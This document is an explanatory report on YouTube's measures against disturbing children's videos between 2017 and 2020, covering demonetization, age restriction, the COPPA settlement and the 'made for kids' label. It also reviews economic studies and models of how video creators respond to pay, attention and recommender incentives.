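No audit has reproduced how a toddler chooses videos. Papadamou's simulated toddler was equally likely to pick any of the ten recommendations, while a real one may tap the brightest picture, or tap nothing and let autoplay continue. Random clicking understates the risk if toddlers prefer the flashiest thumbnails and those lead to worse videos, but overstates it if they mostly return to a few favourite songs. Auditors also usually start with a clean browser or an invented history, whereas a shared account builds up a mixture of a parent's and a child's viewing.

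These audits also leave out the YouTube Kids app. Papadamou and colleagues did not study it because YouTube provides no public data service for it. They noted that, according to YouTube, the app excluded only age-restricted videos unless parents changed the settings, so many of the disturbing videos they found may have been available there. An app can be audited without a data service, however. *When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids* (2025) used automated test accounts that operated the interface of TikTok's mode for under-13s much as a user would. It found that 83% of the mode's videos were not directed at children and that a few were inappropriate.

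Language is another gap in the evidence. Eltaher's accounts skipped every clip that was not in English, to keep the judging consistent. *AutoLike* describes a study in Ethiopia, based on interviews and simulated accounts, in which YouTube could recommend sexual videos after ordinary searches, such as for a television programme. Rates measured in English may be a poor guide to what children see in languages in which YouTube checks videos less carefully.

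Audits also go out of date quickly, because YouTube changes its recommender and creators change their videos. Repeating the same test can show how recommendations have changed. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, created a profile of a 13-year-old girl, ran 100 searches for terms related to eating disorders and examined the first 1,000 videos in the "Up Next" panel. About one in three was harmful, CBS News reported. When the group tested YouTube again in 2026, with simulated girls in the United States, Britain and the European Union, one in nine was harmful, according to MLex's *YouTube has fewer eating disorder recommendations after regulation, group says* (2026). Papadamou's figures for toddlers describe YouTube in 2018 and 2019, while the company was still changing its rules for children's videos.

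## What did YouTube change between 2017 and 2020?

Between June 2017 and January 2020, YouTube acted against disturbing children's videos by refusing to host them, withholding payment for them and keeping them out of recommendations. It relied most on withholding payment. It announced the first rule three weeks before r/ElsaGate opened, in a post about winning back advertisers.

### The first boycott and the first rule

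In early 2017 large companies learned that their advertisements were running on extremist videos, including some by David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader. AT&T, Verizon, GSK and Enterprise stopped advertising on YouTube in March. Pepsi, Walmart, Starbucks, General Motors and others followed within days (Tubefilter, 2017, *PepsiCo, Walmart, Others Join YouTube Ad Freeze*). A Wall Street firm thought the boycott could cost Google as much as $750 million (Ingram, 2017, *Why the YouTube Ad Boycott Could Cost Google $750 Million*). It probably cost much less. In December Axios (2017) reported that the boycott had barely affected Google's revenue for the quarter, and quoted a Google executive who said most of the advertisers had returned.

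On 1 June 2017 YouTube announced stricter rules on which videos could carry advertising. It excluded hateful and demeaning videos, and any that showed family entertainment characters in "violent, sexual, vile, or otherwise inappropriate behavior", even as comedy or satire. A creator who filmed Spider-Man injecting Elsa could now lose the advertising income, but the video stayed online and the recommender could still suggest it.

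YouTube may have been slow to apply the rule, since Engadget (2017) dated its enforcement to August. Reporters were still finding many such videos in November.

### The measures of November 2017

Within a week of the New York Times article of 4 November, Juniper Downs, YouTube's director of policy, said the company would age-restrict these videos when people flagged them. Only logged-in adults can watch age-restricted videos, and the YouTube Kids app excludes them automatically. The videos also earn no advertising income, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google takes steps to crack down on vulgar YouTube videos* (2017). YouTube said it had planned the change before the press coverage, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Vows To Crack Down On Inappropriate Videos Aimed At Children*.

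The rule depended on someone flagging the video, and toddlers don't flag videos. It also did little for a child using a parent's account, because YouTube would treat the child as a logged-in adult.

On 22 November Johanna Wright, a YouTube vice president, announced more measures in *5 ways we're toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube*. YouTube had widened its rules on child endangerment to cover videos that might put a child at risk even if the uploader meant no harm. Under these rules it had closed more than 50 channels and removed thousands of videos in a week. It had also removed ads from 3 million videos since June under the rule on family characters, and had just removed them from another 500,000. Those totals probably include many parodies and mild skits, since the rule made no exception for comedy.

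Wright admitted that some cases were hard to judge. An adult dressed as a children's character might be making a video for toddlers or attending a comic-book convention. YouTube planned to consult more experts and to double the number of outside partners, called "Trusted Flaggers", who report bad videos in this area.

A few days later YouTube gave VICE News the figures now usually quoted for the purge. In one week, it said, it had closed more than 270 accounts, removed over 150,000 videos and turned off comments on more than 625,000. It had also removed ads from almost 2 million videos and more than 50,000 channels that it said were "masquerading as family-friendly content".

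YouTube said it had closed accounts and removed 150,000 videos as part of its action against people who made predatory comments on videos of children. This explanation appears in a longer version of its statement, printed by AdNews in *YouTube 'removes 150k videos' as brand safety pressure mounts*. Only the advertising figures clearly concern fake family videos, and YouTube did not mention deleting those, so 150,000 is not a reliable count of deleted Elsagate videos. AdNews searched YouTube afterwards and still found many unsuitable videos.

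By then advertisers were leaving again, including Adidas, Mars, Hewlett-Packard and Deutsche Bank. VICE News linked the withdrawals to ads that ran beside sexual comments under videos of children, while Cynopsis (2017), a media trade publication, blamed the violent and sexual videos of children's characters. Volunteer moderators told the BBC that YouTube's tools for screening comments had not worked properly for over a year.

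On 4 December Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, promised to bring the number of people "working to address content that might violate our policies" to more than 10,000 in 2018. The total in *Expanding our work against abuse of our platform* covered staff across Google, including existing employees. News reports often described them as 10,000 human reviewers, but Wojcicki did not say how many would review videos or how many would be new.

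### A higher bar for earning money

In January 2018 YouTube raised the minimum for earning advertising income, to keep spammers and impersonators from being paid (YouTube, 2018). Since April 2017 a channel had needed 10,000 total views. It now needed 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year, and these levels still applied in 2026. Existing channels had until 20 February to qualify. Of those that lost their income, 99% had earned less than $100 in the previous year.

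The threshold could stop someone from opening dozens of tiny channels to collect small sums, but a channel with a hit video could still meet it. Davey Orgill's superhero channel had drawn 20 million views in 48 hours. If each view lasted only one minute, the total would be about 333,000 hours, more than 80 times the new requirement. Toy Freaks would also have passed easily. Neal Mohan and Robert Kyncl, the executives who announced the change, acknowledged that one large channel could do a lot of damage and asked creators for ideas.

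YouTube also made watch time one of the requirements for being paid. This gave creators close to the 4,000-hour threshold another reason to make their videos longer, even if the extra length didn't benefit viewers.

### Changes to YouTube Kids

YouTube gave parents more control over its children's app in 2018. That April, Beser's *Introducing new choices for parents to further customize YouTube Kids* announced collections of channels chosen by YouTube's staff and by partners such as Sesame Workshop and PBS Kids. Turning off search now also limited the app to channels that the YouTube Kids team had verified. Previously, children whose parents had turned off search still got recommendations from the app's whole catalogue.

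In September 2018, YouTube launched a stricter option that lets parents choose every video and channel themselves (Beser, 2018). The same post, *New tools for parents and content for older kids*, also announced an "Older" setting with music and gaming videos for ages eight to twelve.

These options remove the problem of a poor proxy almost entirely, because a person decides what the recommender may offer. However, parents have to find the setting and choose what to allow. Families who kept the default settings still depended on filters, and many toddlers never used the app. YouTube later tightened the default too. In *An update on kids and data protection on YouTube*, Wojcicki wrote that by September 2019 it had "drastically" cut the number of channels in the app.

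### Comments, and a second departure by AT&T

AT&T was one of the last companies to return to YouTube after the 2017 boycott. It came back in January 2019, after 22 months, because it saw a "near-zero possibility" that its advertisements would run beside inappropriate videos. Dang (2019), in *AT&T ads returning to YouTube, two years after pulling back over content*, reported that the company had first run three dummy campaigns to see where its advertisements would appear.

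AT&T left again a month later, after the YouTuber Matt Watson found large numbers of sexual comments on innocent videos of young children. Suspicious accounts had apparently copied some of the videos from families. Epic Games, McDonald's, Hasbro and Nestlé also withdrew within a couple of days, and Disney reportedly did too, according to Tubefilter.

YouTube first responded by removing advertising from videos of children that had attracted such comments. The Christian family vlogger Jessica Ballinger lost income on several harmless videos and complained that YouTube was punishing her for what other people wrote. On 28 February, less than a week after announcing that policy, YouTube turned off comments on tens of millions of videos showing children. A small number of creators could keep comments on if they moderated them, as Tubefilter reported in *YouTube Disables Comments On Tens Of Millions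 Of Videos Featuring Kids* (2019). By 26 March, according to the Google executive Tara Walpert Levy, most of the advertisers had returned.

### Limits on recommendations

In January 2019, YouTube began recommending fewer videos that contained harmful misinformation, such as fake cures, or that came close to breaking its rules, which it called "borderline" (YouTube, 2019). In June it also began limiting recommendations of videos that showed children in risky situations. In *An update on our efforts to protect minors and families*, YouTube said it had already applied the limits to tens of millions of videos. It wrote that most videos of children were innocent, but that strangers could still exploit the children in them.

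The New York Times had just reported that YouTube's recommender was gathering ordinary family videos of children for viewers who watched sexual material. Researchers told the newspaper that YouTube could prevent this by turning off recommendations on videos of children, which its software could already identify. YouTube refused because recommendations were the biggest source of traffic and creators relied on them, according to a passage quoted in Streaming Media's *YouTube Highlights Video Policies Meant to Protect Minors*.

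### The settlement of September 2019

The largest change for makers of children's videos came from a privacy law, the 1998 Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). It requires child-directed websites and services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. This includes the identifiers, usually cookies, that companies use to track people across the internet and target ads at them.

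The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened its investigation after 22 advocacy groups complained in April 2018, according to the law firm Willkie's *YouTube settles COPPA complaint for $170 million* (2019). On 4 September 2019, Google and YouTube agreed to pay $136 million to the FTC and $34 million to New York State. The FTC called it by far its largest penalty under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA).

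The complaint alleged that YouTube had tracked viewers of children's channels without telling parents. YouTube described itself as a site for a general audience and told one advertising company that it had no users under 13. But it told the toy maker Hasbro that YouTube was the "#1 website regularly visited by kids". Its staff had also picked children's videos from the main site for the Kids app.

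Under the settlement, YouTube had to build a system that lets channel owners mark videos as directed at children, tell those owners that COPPA may apply to them, and train its staff every year. The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. Rebecca Slaughter, who voted against it, wanted a "technological backstop" to ensure that targeted advertising to children stopped. EPIC, an American privacy group, predicted in *FTC YouTube Settlement Fails to Safeguard Children's Privacy* (2019) that YouTube's business model would change little.

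The settlement did not regulate what the videos showed. A creator could label a frightening Peppa Pig cartoon correctly, and YouTube could run untargeted advertisements on it, without breaking COPPA.

### The "made for kids" label

YouTube began applying its new "made for kids" label on 6 January 2020. Creators had to say whether each of their videos qualified, based on factors such as its subject and its use of children's characters, toys or games. YouTube treated anyone who watched a labelled video as a child, whatever their age. It stopped showing personalised advertisements on these videos and removed comments, live chat, the notification bell and the option to save a video to a playlist.

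Personalised advertisements usually pay more than other advertisements, so honestly labelling a video as made for children could reduce its creator's income. Wojcicki expected a "significant business impact" on family creators and promised $100 million over three years for original children's videos. Creators could avoid the loss by making better-paid videos for adults or by leaving children's videos unlabelled. Economists later measured how creators responded.

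YouTube used software to look for unlabelled children's videos, which partly provided the backstop Slaughter had wanted. But creators decided first whether to label their videos as children's content, and YouTube said it would overrule them only in cases of abuse or error.

### What each measure acted on

| Date | Measure | What it acted on |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | No advertising on misuse of family characters | Creators' earnings |
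| November 2017 | Age restriction | The recommender's choices for children, and earnings |
| November 2017 | Wider rules on child endangerment | What people could upload |
| January 2018 | 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours | Earnings |
| April–September 2018 | Verified and parent-approved channels | The recommender's choices in YouTube Kids |
| February 2019 | Comments off on videos of children | Comments |
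| June 2019 | Fewer recommendations of children in risky situations | The recommender's choices |
| January 2020 | "Made for kids" label | Earnings, data collection and features |

YouTube's measures against fake family videos mainly targeted the makers' earnings. That makes sense if the main problem is adaptation, because most of the known makers wanted advertising money. Targeting earnings does much less to reduce selection loss, because parodies such as the foul-mouthed pony cartoon were never made for toddlers.

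YouTube also had to act quickly for the loss of income to matter. A skit that cost $300 to make and earned $2 per thousand views would break even at 150,000 views, which would take under half an hour at Orgill's pace. If YouTube removed the advertising a week later, the skit would still have made a profit. Wojcicki reported that YouTube was removing nearly 70% of violent extremist videos within eight hours of upload, but gave no such figure for children's videos.

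These measures limited which videos the recommender could score or how much creators gained from a high score, but YouTube still judged what toddlers wanted mainly by watch time.

### Was YouTube protecting children or revenue?

The timing of many of these changes suggests that advertising revenue mattered. Reporters had been writing about violent Peppa Pig videos since 2016, but YouTube announced its first rule against them in a post about advertisers. In 2019, about a week after AT&T and other advertisers left, it banned comments. YouTube had promised more transparency and human review after each advertiser boycott in 2017, according to Axios' *Google plans to have 10,000 human content reviewers in 2018* (2017).

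Timing is weak evidence that advertisers drove the changes, however, because a report of harm to children alarms advertisers and YouTube at the same time. YouTube announced the age restriction, closed Toy Freaks and published Wright's five measures before news of the Adidas and Mars withdrawals broke around 24 November. The limits on recommendations in June 2019 followed a newspaper investigation, with no new boycott.

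The cases in which children's interests conflicted with YouTube's income are more informative. Taking advertising off Ballinger's videos protected the brands but did not stop strangers from writing about her children. The comment ban that replaced it protected children, though it hurt creators somewhat and probably reduced YouTube's engagement. When researchers asked YouTube to stop recommending videos of children altogether, it refused and kept the traffic. That decision also protected honest family channels, which would have lost most of their audience.

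Advertisers probably hastened many of these measures and shaped some of them, especially the rules on which videos could earn money. The threat of lasting losses seems to have mattered more than the losses already suffered, because the first boycott did little harm to Google's revenue. YouTube's staff may well have cared about the children too, but public announcements can't show how much.

### Did the measures work?

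Between July and September 2018, YouTube removed 7.8 million videos of all kinds, 81% of which software had detected first (YouTube, 2018). In the first quarter of 2019, it removed more than 800,000 for breaking child-safety rules, most of them before they had ten views. These totals do not show how many rule-breaking videos remained, and they can rise because YouTube catches more or because people upload more.

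Parents' reports are only slightly more helpful. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 61% of parents who let a young child watch YouTube said they had come across videos there that were unsuitable for children, but some may have been remembering videos from before the purge. When Papadamou and colleagues counted removals in 2019, only some of the disturbing videos they had found had been taken down.

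Later reporting suggests that the worst character videos became harder to find while similar material appeared around video games. In March 2021 Wired found dozens of grotesque or sexualised animations aimed at fans of *Minecraft* and *Among Us*. They appeared on YouTube's topic and hashtag pages for those games, newer features that Wired thought YouTube was moderating poorly. But Wired didn't consider this a repeat of Elsagate, because the videos were not on YouTube Kids, much of the shocking content was only in the thumbnails, and the 2017 purge had made it harder to target children in the more obvious ways.

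In 2022 Newsweek found videos that used characters from horror games popular with children, such as *Five Nights at Freddy's* and *Poppy Playtime*. Some showed drugs, school shootings or violence against children, and YouTube had not age-restricted any of the videos Newsweek found. YouTube replied that the videos were not in the YouTube Kids app, which it recommends for under-13s. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who studies children's safety online, thought this was not enough because children could still reach the videos on the main site.

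Creators may have moved from Elsa to game characters to escape the rules, as we would expect if they adapt to enforcement as well as to the recommender. But children's tastes had also changed, and a creator following popular search terms would have chosen *Among Us* in 2021 even without considering the rules. Neither magazine measured how common the videos were, so we can't tell from their findings whether children saw fewer disturbing videos overall than in 2017.

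Uploaders could also apply the "made for kids" label wrongly. In September 2025 Disney agreed to pay $10 million to settle FTC allegations that it had failed to label many children's videos on YouTube as made for kids. The FTC alleged that Disney had set the label for whole channels instead of individual videos, so cartoons on channels marked "not made for kids" carried targeted advertising. According to the complaint, YouTube had changed the label on more than 300 Disney videos in 2020 and told the company, but Disney kept its policy. The settlement required Disney to review whether its videos were labelled correctly, unless YouTube starts to determine the ages of all its users or drops the label.

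## What do experiments show about how creators respond to incentives?

Several of YouTube's rule changes affected some creators but not similar ones, so economists have treated them as natural experiments. In other experiments, researchers gave randomly chosen people more attention and recorded what they did next. Both kinds of study are better evidence of adaptation than creators' own accounts, because the comparison group shows roughly what creators would have done anyway.

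### Comparing two groups, before and after

Suppose that makers of children's videos upload ten videos a month in 2019 and nine in 2020, after a new rule. The rule may have cost one video a month, but many other things also changed between those years. Now suppose that makers of other videos, whom the rule did not affect, went from ten to twelve. Whatever else happened in 2020 seems to have added two videos a month, so without the rule the children's channels would probably have reached twelve as well. The rule's effect is then a loss of three videos:

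effect = (9 − 10) − (12 − 10) = −3

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the rule. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the trends were parallel before the rule.

Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *COPPAcalypse?*, applied the method to the "made for kids" rules of January 2020. They collected the 1.8 million videos that 5,066 leading American channels in education, entertainment, and film and animation released between July 2018 and December 2020. Before YouTube announced its settlement with the FTC, 697 of the channels had made only children's videos, 597 had made a mixture, and 3,772 had made none. The last group was the comparison group, and until the announcement its uploads and those of the children's channels had followed similar trends.

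### What happened when children's videos earned less

Under the new rules, advertisers could still choose which children's videos to appear beside, but could no longer target individual viewers. One creator gave the researchers figures showing that advertising prices fell by 73%. Before the change, some channels turned off personalised advertising as a trial, and their income fell by 60% to 90%.

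The version of *COPPAcalypse?* published in *Management Science* gives these changes for channels that made only children's videos, relative to the comparison channels:

| Measure | What the researchers counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads | Videos released each week | −18% |
| Original content | Share of videos whose words were mostly new to the channel | −9% |
| Manual captions | Share of videos with captions supplied by the channel, not YouTube's software | −28% |
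| Viewer ratings | Likes per view | −9% |
| Views | New views each week | −20% |

In an earlier abstract, Johnson and colleagues reported a 13% fall in uploads. They calculated this from the logarithm of uploads plus one, which understates percentage changes for channels that upload little. For a channel releasing 1.7 videos a week, the average for children's channels, the same result means a fall of about 19%.

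Channels that cut their uploads also filled a larger share of their remaining videos with old material. Combining the drops in uploads and originality (0.82 × 0.91 ≈ 0.75) suggests that they released about a quarter fewer original videos. This estimate is rough because the researchers could measure originality only from English transcripts and left out the most prolific channels.

About a third of the fall in uploads came between the announcement in September 2019 and the start of the rules in January 2020. In 2020, 17.5% of the children's channels uploaded nothing, compared with about 5% of the comparison channels. Channels that had made both children's and other videos found it easier to switch, and 36% of them made no children's videos that year.

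An 18% fall in uploads is modest if prices fell by anything like 70%. Johnson and colleagues suggest that some creators had other income, such as sponsorship, merchandise or advertising in the YouTube Kids app, which had never used personalised advertisements. A creator with a popular channel may also keep uploading for much less profit.

### Did the recommender change too?

The 2024 draft and the published abstract describe YouTube's changes differently. According to the draft, YouTube removed all personalisation from children's videos, including personalised search and recommendations. According to the published abstract, YouTube limited personalisation, for example in advertisements, notifications to subscribers and playlists. The abstract does not mention recommendations.

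What the study tested depends on whether YouTube's recommender also lost its information about each viewer. If YouTube changed only the advertisements and the tools that bring viewers back, the study mainly measures how creators respond to lower income and a smaller audience. If the recommender lost that information too, children may have watched less and liked fewer of the videos they saw because YouTube was worse at finding what suited them. The same video could then get a lower rating.

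The pattern by channel size gives some support to the second account. In the draft, views fell by 36% for the smallest quarter of children's channels and hardly changed for the largest quarter. A recommender that knows little about a viewer tends to offer whatever is popular, which favours famous channels. But losing notifications may also hurt little-known channels more than famous ones. Johnson and colleagues say they cannot separate the loss of personalised advertising from the other changes.

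Under either explanation, YouTube kept rewarding engagement. "Up next" suggestions rely mostly on the video now playing, so they don't need a viewer's personal history. A recommender can still learn that people who play one counting song tend to stay for another, so a creator who held children's attention for longer presumably still got more recommendations. The study therefore did not test what happens when a recommender gives less weight to watch time.

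### Were the videos worse?

All three measures of quality are weak for toddlers. Repetition helps small children learn, and parents may want a long compilation of familiar songs, especially since YouTube had stopped them from saving children's videos to playlists. Captions can help a six-year-old learn to read but are useless to a one-year-old. Likes on children's channels were rare even before the change, and many presumably came from parents or older siblings. None of the measures covers violence or frightening scenes, so the study does not show whether Elsagate-style videos became more or less common.

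Still, the three measures fell together, and each is a plausible sign that creators were spending less on their videos. A channel that stops paying for accurate captions has probably cut other costs too.

The researchers took their channels from a list of the most popular ones in June 2021, so channels that had shrunk badly after the change are missing, and the true losses may have been larger. Advertisers may have moved money to the comparison channels, which would exaggerate the difference between the two groups. To check this, the researchers compared the children's channels with similar channels a year earlier and found almost the same fall in uploads. For the mixed channels, the same check cut the estimated fall by more than half. The pandemic began two months into the new rules, and children at home from school probably watched more, which would hide part of the loss of views.

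Some of the apparent move away from children's videos may have been relabelling. A creator whose videos suited both 12- and 13-year-olds could stop marking them as made for kids. Johnson and colleagues give Disney, which later settled an FTC case over mislabelling, as one example of a mixed channel.

Kircher and Foerderer, whose work Johnson and colleagues discuss, similarly found that uploads fell by 9.6% across 1,676 educational channels from several English-speaking countries.

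### Losing a small income

In 2018, YouTube began to require 1,000 subscribers for a share of advertising income, which made a sharper comparison possible. A creator with 980 subscribers was probably much like one with 1,020, but only the second could keep earning. Comparing people just above and just below a cut-off is called a regression discontinuity design.

Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh (2023), in *Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply*, used it to study 484 German creators with between 900 and 1,200 subscribers. Over the next six months, creators who had lost their income uploaded 2.8 fewer videos a month than those who had kept it, a large difference given the sample average of 3.2. The share of likes among reactions to their videos was also 4.8 percentage points lower. They used about 25 fewer different keywords a month, which the researchers interpret as covering fewer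 topics. However, a creator who uploads fewer videos will use fewer keywords even without giving up any topic.

Nearly all the creators YouTube removed from its partner program had been earning very little, so hardly any of those who stopped uploading can have done so for the money alone. The researchers think many were upset to lose their partner status. The fall in uploads came mainly from experienced creators, who had spent longer building a channel and may have felt the rejection more. But the study cannot separate the effect of losing status from the effect of losing income, because YouTube took away both at once.

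The estimates are also fragile. Narrowing the range of subscriber counts left the effects about the same size but no longer statistically significant, and widening it made them much smaller. The researchers also had to leave out the roughly 46% of creators in their original sample who had disappeared from YouTube by late 2020. The study is reasonable evidence that small creators respond to losing their partner status, but it gives a poor estimate of the size of that response.

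### Room for more advertising

Until November 2015, few creators seem to have known that a video had to be at least ten minutes long to have extra ad breaks. That month, YouTube introduced an editing tool that made the rule obvious. Kerkhof (2024), in *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, used the tool's introduction to test whether creators who can earn more from advertising copy popular videos or make something different.

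The study covers more than 15,000 German creators and over a million videos. Creators who cared most about money were probably the most likely to lengthen their videos, so comparing them with those who did not would be misleading. Kerkhof instead looked at how long each creator's videos typically were before the tool arrived. A creator whose videos ran for nine minutes needed only one more minute to reach ten, while one at three minutes needed seven. Neither had chosen that length with the rule in mind, so it was largely a matter of chance who could easily get extra advertising.

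According to Kerkhof, creators who gained the option to show more ads became about 20 percentage points less likely to make a mainstream video, from a starting level of about 45%. A video counted as mainstream if it used any of the top 1% of keywords by views in its category that month. These creators also uploaded about two more videos a month. The effect came from channels with at least 1,000 subscribers, which had enough viewers for the extra ads to be worthwhile.

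Kerkhof's explanation is that viewers put up with advertisements in order to watch a video. If a creator adds more of them to a video on a subject that many others cover, viewers can easily find a similar video with fewer. A creator with an unusual subject is less likely to lose viewers this way. In an earlier study that Kerkhof discusses, Sun and Zhu (2013) found the opposite on a Chinese blogging site, where bloggers moved towards popular topics once they received a share of advertising income. The advertisements on those blogs were unobtrusive, so readers had little reason to leave. Sun and Zhu also found that the bloggers' work improved.

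Toddlers may be more like the readers of those blogs. A child who does not recognise an advertisement, or cannot work the player, is unlikely to look for a similar video with fewer ad breaks. Makers of videos for small children may therefore have less reason to avoid crowded subjects such as Elsa and Spider-Man, though Kerkhof did not test this. The tool also had almost no effect on the length of music videos, so the result may not apply to nursery rhymes.

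Kerkhof's method also cannot fully separate the effect of the ad money from the effect of video length. Creators got the extra ad breaks by making longer videos, and a longer video may suit different subjects and collect more watch time.

### Attention without pay

Most people who post online earn nothing from it, so researchers can use other platforms to study the effect of attention separately from the effect of money. Huang and Narayanan (2020) ran a field experiment on an image-sharing network that increased the attention and recognition members received. Members posted more of their work, formed more connections and used the image-creation software more. Srinivasan (2023) analysed two billion Reddit posts and a sample from TikTok, and found that people whose posts went viral more than doubled their output for a month.

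People who post more may repeat what won them attention or try something new. Huang, Kaul and Narayanan study this question in *Novelty in Content Creation*, using image-recognition software on an art-sharing network. Burtch, He and colleagues (2022) tested it on Reddit in *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?* by anonymously giving Gold Awards to posts by 905 randomly chosen users over two months. The winners wrote longer posts and posted more often, especially if they were new to the site. Their later posts also stayed closer to what had won the award. Because the awards were random, the winners were learning from a signal that contained no information about quality. A YouTube creator could easily make the same mistake after a lucky hit.

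*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, on 4.9 million Twitter users. Twitter ranked posts by how likely each reader was to engage with them. For two weeks, the experiment raised the scores of posts by randomly chosen users, so more people saw and responded to them. The researchers then estimated how much one extra response, such as a like or a reply, changed what each user did over the following two weeks.

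Most users barely reacted to an extra response. On average, it led a user to spend 8.4 more seconds on Twitter over the two weeks, but each user in the most responsive 1% spent at least 2.12 more minutes. Among 100 typical users who each receive one extra response, the most responsive person would account for at least 15% of the extra time (127 of 840 seconds). Users also wrote more posts, and this effect was larger in relative terms than the effect on how often they liked other people's posts.

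The responsive users tended to have older accounts and more followers, but used Twitter less regularly. Mummalaneni and colleagues suggest that a platform could show their posts more widely to increase their activity. They point out that boosting everyone would achieve nothing, since the ranking would stay the same. Creators on YouTube also compete for a limited number of places.

If YouTube creators vary as much as Twitter users do in how strongly they respond to incentives, a recommender could change the supply of videos considerably even if most creators ignored it. The few who respond strongly would make more videos, and others might copy them, as happened with the superhero skits. However, most of the Twitter users in the experiment were not running businesses, and the researchers measured how much people posted, not what the posts were like.

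### Less money or less optimization?

Children's videos got worse on all three of Johnson's measures of quality after their makers lost much of their incentive to chase views in 2020. The German creators who lost their income in 2018 also received a smaller share of likes. These results count against the simple view that weaker incentives lead to better videos.

But paying creators less per view is not the same as reducing the pressure to optimize for views. In 2020 YouTube cut the income from children's videos but kept a recommender that rewarded engagement. In an invented example, a creator can make an original episode for $3,000 that gets a million views, or a compilation of old clips for $100 that gets 300,000. At $5 per thousand views, the episode makes a profit of $2,000 and the compilation $1,400, so the creator makes the episode. If the rate falls by 73%, to $1.35, the episode loses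 $1,650 and the compilation still makes $305, so the creator switches to compilations even though the recommender hasn't changed.

Suppose the rate stays at $5 but the recommender stops promoting recycled clips, and the compilation gets only 50,000 views. It makes $150, and the creator goes back to the episode. This change removes a reward for gaming the recommender without cutting the money that pays for better work.

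A general pay cut is therefore likely to favour whatever is cheapest to make, which could include costume skits as well as compilations. Demonetizing one kind of video avoids this problem because other creators keep their income. This is a reason to prefer YouTube's 2017 rule on family characters to a measure that lowers earnings from all children's videos, provided YouTube can identify the right videos.

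More money does not reliably bring better videos. When creators in Kerkhof's study became able to show more ads, their videos got more views but a smaller share of likes. Viewers may have disliked the extra ads, but creators who can earn more from each video also have more reason to hold viewers' attention by any means.

None of these studies changed what the recommender rewarded while keeping creators' pay the same. YouTube's 2012 switch to ranking videos by watch time came closer, but it applied to every creator at once, which left no comparison group. YouTube also opened its Partner Program to almost everyone that year, so pay changed along with the ranking.

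## What do economic models predict when creators compete for engagement?

In a mathematical model, economists and computer scientists can change what a recommender rewards while leaving creators' pay alone, which none of the experiments did. The researchers specify what creators want, how much money or effort each option takes and how the recommender chooses, and work out which videos creators would make. The models leave out most of real life, but readers can trace each prediction to the assumption behind it.

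### What an equilibrium is

Most of these models predict what creators will do in equilibrium, when no creator could gain by changing course alone. Suppose two creators compete for an audience worth 6 units of money, and the one who spends more on a video wins it. If one spends 3, the other will spend slightly more, and they will outbid each other until they approach 6. At that point the loser would do better to spend nothing. But if the loser drops out, the winner can cut back to almost nothing, and the bidding starts again.

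No fixed pair of amounts is stable, but a random pattern is. Suppose each creator picks an amount between 0 and 6, with every amount equally likely. Spending *x* then beats the rival with probability *x*/6, so the expected profit is

6 × (*x* / 6) − *x* = 0

for any *x* up to 6. Neither creator can do better by choosing differently. Economists call this a mixed equilibrium, because the players choose at random, and here the competition uses up the whole prize. Zhu, Xie and Cheung (2025), in *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, think random choice suits online creators, who can experiment from one burst of attention to the next.

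Real creators may never settle into an equilibrium, so a model's equilibrium is not a forecast of what they will do. In *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems*, Acharya, Vangala and colleagues (2024) caution against treating their model's equilibria as definitive.

### A model of quality and gaming

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) presents a model in which each creator makes one video and chooses how much quality and how much gaming to put into it. Both raise engagement, but quality makes the video better for the viewer and gaming makes it worse. In the paper's YouTube example, gaming is a flashy title or thumbnail. Where the recommender rewards watch time, gaming is whatever keeps people watching after they have stopped benefiting.

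The creators choose what to make at the same time, and then a viewer arrives. The recommender shows the video with the highest engagement among those the viewer wouldn't reject. Its creator earns a fixed sum, but every creator pays the cost of production. A viewer's utility measures how much better off they are watching than doing something else, so they leave if it falls below zero.

In a simple version, with *q* for quality and *g* for gaming,

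engagement = *q* + *g*

cost = *q* + 0.2*g*

utility = *q* − *g* / *t*

where *t* is the viewer's tolerance for gaming. An adult with a tolerance of 1 leaves if *g* is greater than *q*. A toddler with a tolerance of 4 stays until *g* is more than four times *q*, for reasons such as not noticing that a video makes no sense.

Suppose a creator needs an engagement score of 10. Gaming the metric adds a point with a fifth of the effort that quality takes, so the creator replaces quality with gaming until any more would make the viewer leave.

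| Video with a score of 10 | Quality | Gaming | Cost | Worth by the adult's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure quality | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Cheapest an adult will watch | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Cheapest a toddler will watch | 2 | 8 | 3.6 | −6 |

The adult gains nothing from watching, even though half the video's score comes from quality. The toddler's video costs 40% less to make than the adult's, and an adult would switch it off. If viewers never left, the creator would use only gaming and spend 2.

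### Quality and gaming rise together

Immorlica and colleagues prove that, when viewers are all alike and gaming takes some money or effort, a video with more gaming has at least as much quality as one with less. Creators add gaming to win, but more gaming pushes viewers towards leaving, so creators have to add quality to compensate instead of specialising in clickbait. In the example, a creator aiming for a score of 5 would set gaming and quality both at 2.5, and one aiming for 10 would set both at 5. MrBeast's videos fit this description fairly well, since he spends heavily on them and also wants the most extreme titles he can justify.

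The result depends on viewers leaving. When viewers differ in tolerance, it also holds only among videos aimed at the same kind of viewer. In the table, the toddler's video has more gaming and lower quality than the adult's, so gaming and quality may not rise together in a catalogue that serves both audiences.

Immorlica and colleagues tested the prediction on survey data from 1,730 Twitter users, who had answered questions about the top ten posts in their personalised and chronological feeds. The researchers measured gaming by how angry the author seemed to the reader, on a scale from 0 to 4, and quality by the number of likes. Angrier posts tended to have more likes, but the correlation was weak, at 0.13 in the personalised feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For non-political posts in the chronological feed, it was practically zero.

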